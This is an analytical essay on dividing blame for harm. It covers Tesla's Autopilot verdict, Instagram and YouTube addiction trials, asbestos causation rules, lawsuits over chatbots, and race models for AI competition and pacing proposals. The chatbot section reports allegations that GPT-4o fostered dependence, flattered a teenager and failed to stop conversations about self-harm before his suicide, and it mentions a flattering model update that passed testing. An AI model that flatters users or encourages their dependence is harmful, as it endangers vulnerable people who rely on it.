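On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps the driver steer and control speed. According to Carrier Management (2026), McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car passed a stop sign and hit an SUV parked off the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled separately, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami in 2025.

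The plaintiffs named three features the car lacked. Geofencing would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road. A camera could have checked whether he was watching the road. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might have stopped the car before it reached the SUV.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that none of these features was customary in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. Buyers also would not have expected the car to take back control from a driver who, like McGee, was overriding the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator. More sensitive braking could also have caused rear-end collisions by making cars stop for imaginary hazards. Uber's engineers had switched off their car's emergency brake because they too worried about false alarms.

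The brief adds that no car in existence in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This claim assumes that McGee would have behaved the same way in any car, but the car may have affected his behaviour. He might have left his phone on the floor if he had known that Autopilot was unavailable. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much, and the jury heard public claims about Autopilot by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Electrek, a trade site critical of the company, says Tesla had used those claims for years to sell the feature. If they made drivers less attentive, McGee's inattention was partly an effect of Tesla's conduct as well as a cause of the crash.

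The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Michigan Public (2025) reported $129 million in total compensatory damages, the money that makes up for a loss. The table shows how the amount owed was calculated from the verdict.

| Part of the verdict | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's share of the compensation | 67% of $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share of the compensation | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
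| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set separately by the jury | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla does not owe McGee's share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million for its 33% share of the fault, before any punitive damages.

More than 80% of what Tesla owes in the case is punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. The percentages of fault did not determine this amount. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury had to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how bad its misconduct was, and how much money it had. The award could not be large enough to destroy the company. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion at the time, so the $200 million in punitive damages was 0.02% of its value, or $20 for someone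 with $100,000.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla even though it considered the driver mainly responsible. But a party's share of responsibility doesn't determine whether it was reckless. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant because punitive damages depend on the company's own conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argues that Florida law doesn't allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met all industry standards.

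The 33% could still limit the punitive damages, because the parties agreed before the trial to cap them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says the cap is three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total it owes to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it is three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, so the cap would have no effect. If the jury had assigned Tesla 67% instead, the $200 million punitive award would have been within the cap on either reading.

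Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The business groups also warn that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety technology, since Tesla is paying for the faults of a feature it could have left out. That is possible, but if a company never had to pay when drivers relied too much on its product, it would have little reason to stop exaggerating what the product could do. The jury did not have to predict the verdict's effect on safety, which depends on which of these incentives is stronger.

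### The Los Angeles social media trial

In early 2026, a California jury considered whether the design of Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube had harmed a woman known as Kaley. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) lists the features her lawyers called addictive: endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters.

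The lawyers concentrated on design partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury therefore had to separate the effect of the design features from that of the content. This is hard if the two interact. Automatic playback of dull videos would probably not keep a child watching for long, and fascinating videos might do less harm if they stopped after ten minutes. In such cases, nobody can measure how much of the harm came from each. A court can still decide whether the design was a cause by asking whether a different design would have prevented harm even with the same posts.

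The evidence about Meta's business aims included an internal document saying that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". Another memo reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that a company making money from children had to do so responsibly, not that making money was wrong in itself. The documents mattered because they suggested that executives knew who was using the product and had a reason to keep them using it.

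Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drew the opposite conclusion from the same commercial incentives, asking why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. His argument works for products that users can easily give up, but people also keep using things that harm them, which was Kaley's complaint. The jury didn't have to decide whether Meta sought young users because it had rivals or simply because they were profitable, since either motive could support a finding that Meta had been careless.

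The companies blamed other causes. Kaley's medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. But Kaley did not have to prove that the apps were the main cause. Under California's standard jury instructions, negligence has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. Conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

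On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that each one's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The vote was ten to two on every question (Good Morning America, 2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it and YouTube for 30%. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages. According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), these were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta therefore owed $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million.

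The jury was dividing responsibility for compensation between two companies, which it could do without knowing how much of Kaley's illness would have disappeared if neither company's app had existed. Its percentages therefore don't show that Instagram caused 70% of the illness. They add up to 100, which leaves nothing for the abuse at home, for competition for teenagers' attention, or for Snapchat and TikTok, whose owners settled before the trial.

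The jury in this case divided punitive damages in the same proportion as fault, assigning Meta 70% of both the compensatory and punitive awards. Tesla, by contrast, was assigned 33% of the fault but all of the punitive damages, which were about 4.7 times its share of the compensatory damages. One of the Los Angeles jurors said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it." Yet $6 million is tiny for companies worth trillions, and Lanier said he had expected more. We can't infer from the jury's wish to send a message how strongly the verdict affected the companies' incentives.

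Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June. She held that Section 230 does not cover a company's design choices, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw there (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that YouTube did so less than a week later. In August, a federal appeals court rejected the companies' attempt to stop thousands of similar cases. The court held that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued (Axios, 2026, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*), so they can still use the law to argue that they should not have to pay.

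Other cases ended without a verdict. In a separate federal trial, lawyers for the states accused Meta of putting profits ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children to end that trial and settle the claims of 47 states. In November, Snap, the last defendant in the second Los Angeles trial, also settled, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements can change how companies behave, but they don't show what caused the harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid the publicity and expense of a trial.

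### When nobody can tell which exposure did the harm

In both trials, the jurors could at least hear how one person came to harm, but sometimes the only evidence is statistical. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something more likely than not caused the harm, and many have turned this into a rule about relative risk, which is the risk with an exposure divided by the risk without it.

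If an exposure multiplies the risk by R and never prevents the disease, its attributable fraction is 1 − 1/R, which is more than half only if R is greater than 2. A claimant therefore has to show that the exposure more than doubled the risk.

In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not apply this rule. Enid Costello had breathed small amounts of asbestos while working in the office of a steel drum factory, as well as traces in the general air. She died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and her daughter sued the employer. Luo and colleagues give a relative risk of about 1.18, so there was only about a 15% chance that Costello would have stayed well without the factory's asbestos. The court still held the employer fully liable because its asbestos had materially increased the risk.

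Suppose 118 people with the same exposure became ill and each lost $1 million. About 100 of them would have become ill anyway, and the factory caused the other 18 cases, or $18 million of harm. The table compares what the employer would pay under three rules.

| Rule | Paid to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only if the exposure more than doubled the risk | $0 | $0 |
| Pay in proportion to the probability of having caused the illness | About $153,000 | $18 million |
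| Pay in full for a material increase in risk | $1 million | $118 million |

Only the middle rule makes the employer pay for the amount of harm it probably caused, although the rule underpays the 18 people the employer made ill and gives something to 100 others whose illness had another cause. The doubling rule can also make an employer pay too much. With a relative risk of 2.5, the exposure would have caused 60% of the cases, but the employer would have to compensate everyone who became ill.

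British judges made an exception for mesothelioma because doctors can't tell which asbestos fibres caused a tumour. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and each could have avoided liability by blaming the others. The NESS test would not have helped, because nobody knew which exposures belonged to a set sufficient to cause the disease. In 2006, Britain's highest court ruled that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma. The employer in *Sienkiewicz* therefore had to pay 100% because of a decision about who should pay when science can't identify the cause, not because anyone had measured its causal share.

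The choice between these rules could decide a case about an AI disaster. In the earlier example, racing raised the risk from 90% to 98%, a relative risk of only 1.09. Under the doubling rule, a company sued for racing would pay nothing because its technology was so dangerous even when handled carefully, which is a strange reason to excuse it. The claimant could instead compare releasing the system with not releasing it. If not releasing it would have reduced the risk to zero, the company would easily fail the same test.

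### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have begun to sue AI companies much as Kaley sued the social media companies. One early question was whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot company for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury divided the fault.

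The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. They blame both the design of GPT-4o and the speed of its release. Their complaint alleges that GPT-4o encouraged dependence through features such as its memory of personal details, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to agree with users. The parents argue that a safer design would have ended conversations about self-harm, and they note that the chatbot could already refuse requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that OpenAI moved the release forward to the day before a Google event and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied causing the death, answering that Raine had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

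Hurry is harder to prove as a cause than design, because it comes earlier in the chain of events. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a safer design would have prevented a death, and a 60% chance that the company would have adopted that design if it had finished its tests. If these probabilities can be multiplied, the chance that hurry was necessary for the death is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Only the claim about the design would meet the more-likely-than-not standard. OpenAI's later flattering update passed the company's standard tests, which shows why a longer test might not have found the problem.

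Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a reason to emphasize design even when they believe competition led to it. Evidence that the company rushed can still help them show negligence, and a jury may add punitive damages if it thinks executives knowingly ignored a danger. Verdicts in such cases could make design look like the main cause of harm from AI, partly because its role is easier to prove than that of competition.

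If a jury accepted everything the Raines alleged about the release, Google's event would partly explain why OpenAI shortened its tests. But Google did nothing wrong by scheduling the event, and the Raines did not sue Google. The jury could divide fault between OpenAI and anyone else whose conduct was careless, but it could not assign a share to the competition between the companies. Any percentage it assigned to OpenAI would include OpenAI's decision to hurry in response to Google.

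## From causal shares to a choice of remedy

A legislator or funder who has divided responsibility for a risk between competition and AI design still has to decide what to change, whereas a jury's work ends once it has divided the fault. The cause with the larger share may be the wrong one to act on, because the choice depends on how far each available remedy would reduce the risk, what it would cost, and what other people are already doing.

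### Two remedies for one race

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is 1 − μ/n when enmity is 1, where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. Suppose five teams are racing and μ is 1. One remedy would reduce the number of teams to two, and another would raise μ to 2.

| Remedy | Risk of disaster | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
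| Two teams instead of five | 50% | 30 |
| μ of 2 instead of 1 | 60% | 20 |
| Both | 0% | 80 |

The two remedies' separate gains add up to 50 points, but using both removes all 80. Under the Shapley value, competition accounts for 45 points, or 56% of the risk, and technology for 35 points, or 44%.

Now suppose a campaign for a law leaving only two developers has a 10% chance of success, while a research programme that costs the same has a 50% chance of raising μ to 2. On average, the campaign would remove 3 points of risk and the research 10, so the research is the better choice even though technology has the smaller causal share.

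The choice of remedy also depends on what has already happened. If mergers had left only two teams, the same research programme would remove 25 points on average instead of 10. In other cases the remedies overlap. For the automated company that made a million decisions, either better human checks or a more reliable system alone removed about 99% of the risk, so adding the other would remove almost no more.

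With a residual technical risk of 20%, both remedies together would leave a 20% risk instead of zero.

### Slowing every developer

The leading proposals on incentives would slow all the developers instead of reducing their number. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of this automation. Such tools would not reduce the risk by themselves, but they could make a later agreement more likely to hold, because a company that could check whether its rivals had slowed down would have less reason to fear cheating.

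In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the most advanced models. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to make its successors more capable.

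Safety researchers could still use the new model during the wait. This partly answers the argument, which *Against racing to AGI* attributes to supporters of racing, that slower progress in capabilities might also slow alignment research because researchers need capable systems to study and to help with their work.

The table gives estimates of how long a waiting period would delay three milestones. The first two columns of estimates are from Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and the last is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

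| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays to superintelligence are longer than the waiting period because each new generation of models has to wait. Researchers carry on with the previous model in the meantime, which limits the delays because that model is only slightly weaker. The estimates all rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

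In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work, but none of these waiting periods would provide that much. If the delay kept growing at the rate implied by the two figures for superintelligence, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Amodei also believes the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Lifland doubts that developers will know within a year or two, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence.

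The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop. Slowing a little helps if the fog is about to lift, so how strongly the comparison supports stopping depends on how quickly safety research is likely to progress.

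### When one company slows down alone

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It will try a 14-day waiting period, and it has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models' capabilities to safety-related work. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

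Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep finding improvements for the postponed model. The effect is therefore small partly because research continued, not only because Anthropic acted alone. If every company had postponed one training run and continued its research, dangerous capabilities might still have arrived only days later.

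The estimate also measures time rather than risk. Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If that work prevented a serious flaw, it could be worth much more than three days, but we can't judge how likely that is from the estimate of the delay.

The race model shows more directly why a company achieves little alone. Suppose one of the five teams takes every precaution while the other four keep their safety level at 0.2. The careful team has about one chance in 16,000 of winning, so the risk stays at almost 80%. If the other four realize that they have one fewer serious rival, they raise their safety level to 0.25, and the risk falls to about 75%. In Gan's model of three companies, one that slowed down alone did more good, but still much less than a common rule.

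Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals should slow down when a company credibly commits to caution, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. A delay that ends in January is a weak commitment because rivals know the company will soon resume training. A permanent waiting period that outsiders could check would be stronger.

Amodei relies on a different kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the better practices don't make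 up for this if even the best are inadequate.

Acting alone may cost companies less than they fear. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell in September after the heads of several companies called for a general slowdown. Investors may tolerate a short delay to one model more easily than slower progress across the industry.

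### The law and the incumbents

Companies could achieve more by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law may forbid it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would require a government waiver. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for one. Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

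The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding to slow down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, companies will have to choose between acting alone, which does little, and waiting for Congress, which may take years. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American legislation as largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses from January and could pass a bill, but the White House might resist it.

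Another objection is that new rules would protect the companies already in the lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of shaping regulation for its own benefit (regulatory capture). But a rule can benefit incumbents and still reduce the risk. In the race model, a law that kept three of the five teams out would do both. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may want common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

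Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on its details. A waiting period hurts the company with the strongest new model most, so it could help others catch up. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company more in proportion to its income. If a rule left fewer competitors, people might pay higher prices, and a few executives would have more power. A legislator should count these effects as drawbacks of the remedy, but they don't change the estimate of how much risk competition causes.

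### When limits on resources backfire

A government could try to slow the race by limiting developers' computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this can backfire when there are only a few firms, because they may cut safety as well as speed. Suppose two firms each have 100 units of computing power and use 60 for speed and 40 for safety, and a government then reduces each firm's total to 70. If both firms fear falling behind, each might cut speed by only 10 units and safety by 20. AGI would arrive somewhat later, but with half as much safety work each month.

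Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they have the resources for both safety and progress. The model also provides a case for a public AI project that puts safety before speed, since private firms might respond by becoming more cautious.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's plan to block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities. A limit that applied only to capabilities research would avoid the problem in the example, because a firm could not get around it by taking computing power from safety research. But inspectors would have to distinguish the two kinds of research, which could be hard when the same experiment makes a model both more useful and more obedient.

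### When companies spend a safety gain on speed

On the design side, researchers could make precautions cheaper or build less dangerous systems, such as the question-answering AI that Bengio and colleagues propose. A common worry is that competing companies would use any gain in safety to go faster. Researchers can use the race model to work out when this would happen.

The table again starts with five teams and a μ of 1. In the second row, each precaution slows a team half as much as before. In the last two rows, a new design gives some chance of success even without precautions, and precautions reduce the remaining danger in proportion to the level of safety.

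| Change in the technology | Safety level the teams choose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 80% |
| Precautions cost half as much speed | 0.4 | 60% |
| Design works safely 10% of the time without precautions | 0.09 | 82% |
| Design works safely 50% of the time without precautions | 0 | 50% |

Halving the speed that teams must give up for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. The teams give up as much speed as before and get twice as much safety.

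The design that is 10% safe without precautions increases the risk. Each precaution now removes less danger, because the design has already removed some, but it still slows a team down just as much. The teams therefore drop more than half of their precautions. With the 50% design they drop all of them, but the design is so much safer that the risk still falls. If only two teams were racing, the 50% design would leave the risk at 50%, because they would drop all their precautions.

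A minimum standard could preserve the gain. If the law required all five teams to keep their safety level at 0.2, the 10% design would reduce the risk from 80% to 72% instead of raising it to 82%. A funder who supports research on safer designs may therefore also need to support rules about how developers use them.

These results depend on the assumption that precautions slow a company down. If customers pay more for a reliable system, a company might keep some precautions for commercial reasons. But a successful product can also attract new competitors, as ChatGPT did in Nielsen's account.

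### Working on the smaller cause

Someone who is sure that competition accounts for most of the risk may still do more good by working on design, and someone who is sure that design does may do more good by working on competition. One possible reason is that the smaller cause is easier to change. In the example with the two remedies, the research programme was five times as likely to succeed as the campaign, which more than made up for its smaller effect.

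Another possible reason is that fewer people work on the smaller cause. The first people to join a field usually take the best opportunities, so later ones tend to add less. Suppose doubling the number of people working on competition would remove 10 points of risk, and doubling the number working on design would remove 4. If 2,000 people already work on competition and 200 on design, 100 newcomers would remove about 0.7 points by working on competition and 2.3 by working on design. These numbers are invented, and the real ones might favour work on competition, as Critch argued.

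A small field isn't always a good opportunity. A problem may have few people working on it because earlier attempts failed, or because nobody has the authority to solve it. A funder should ask both how many people are in the field and what the last few to join achieved.

How quickly a remedy works can also matter more than the size of the cause it addresses. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) forecasts that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic therefore favours work that could lead to a pause or a major slowdown within six to twelve months. For people without technical skills, that means persuading AI companies directly or lobbying California's government. Jurkovic would lobby Washington for a slowdown mainly if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

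Technical researchers outside AI companies could prepare for a pause by measuring how the companies use their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. Even someone who thinks slowing the race is the best remedy therefore has a reason to work on design, because the safety of the systems will matter most if attempts to slow the race fail.

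The argument depends heavily on when superintelligence is expected. If it were 15 years away, a ten-year research programme on a safer design could be the best choice. If it were two years away, the same programme would finish too late, however large a share of the risk came from design.

### Judging a claim about the real cause

If a commentator writes that the race is the real cause of the danger, a reader can test the claim by asking four questions, which the five-team example illustrates.

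1. What is the alternative? Competition accounts for all 80 points of risk if we compare the five teams with a single team, but only 30 points if we compare them with two.
2. What does the percentage measure? Leaving two teams would remove 38% of the risk, while competition's Shapley share was 56%. The first figure predicts what would happen if only the number of teams changed. The second divides the credit for changing both the competition and the technology.
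3. What residual technical risk does the commentator assume? With no residual risk, leaving two teams reduces the risk from 80% to 50%. With a residual risk of 90%, it reduces the risk only from 98% to 95%.
4. Which remedy follows, and how likely is it to work? A law with a 10% chance of leaving only two teams would remove 3 points on average if there were no residual risk, but only 0.3 points if the residual risk were 90%.

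If the commentator doesn't give a figure for the residual risk, the reader can try a low one and a high one. If the same remedy is best at both figures, the reader can support it without settling the dispute about the technology. Otherwise, the reader needs evidence about how safe a careful developer could be before accepting the commentator's recommendation.
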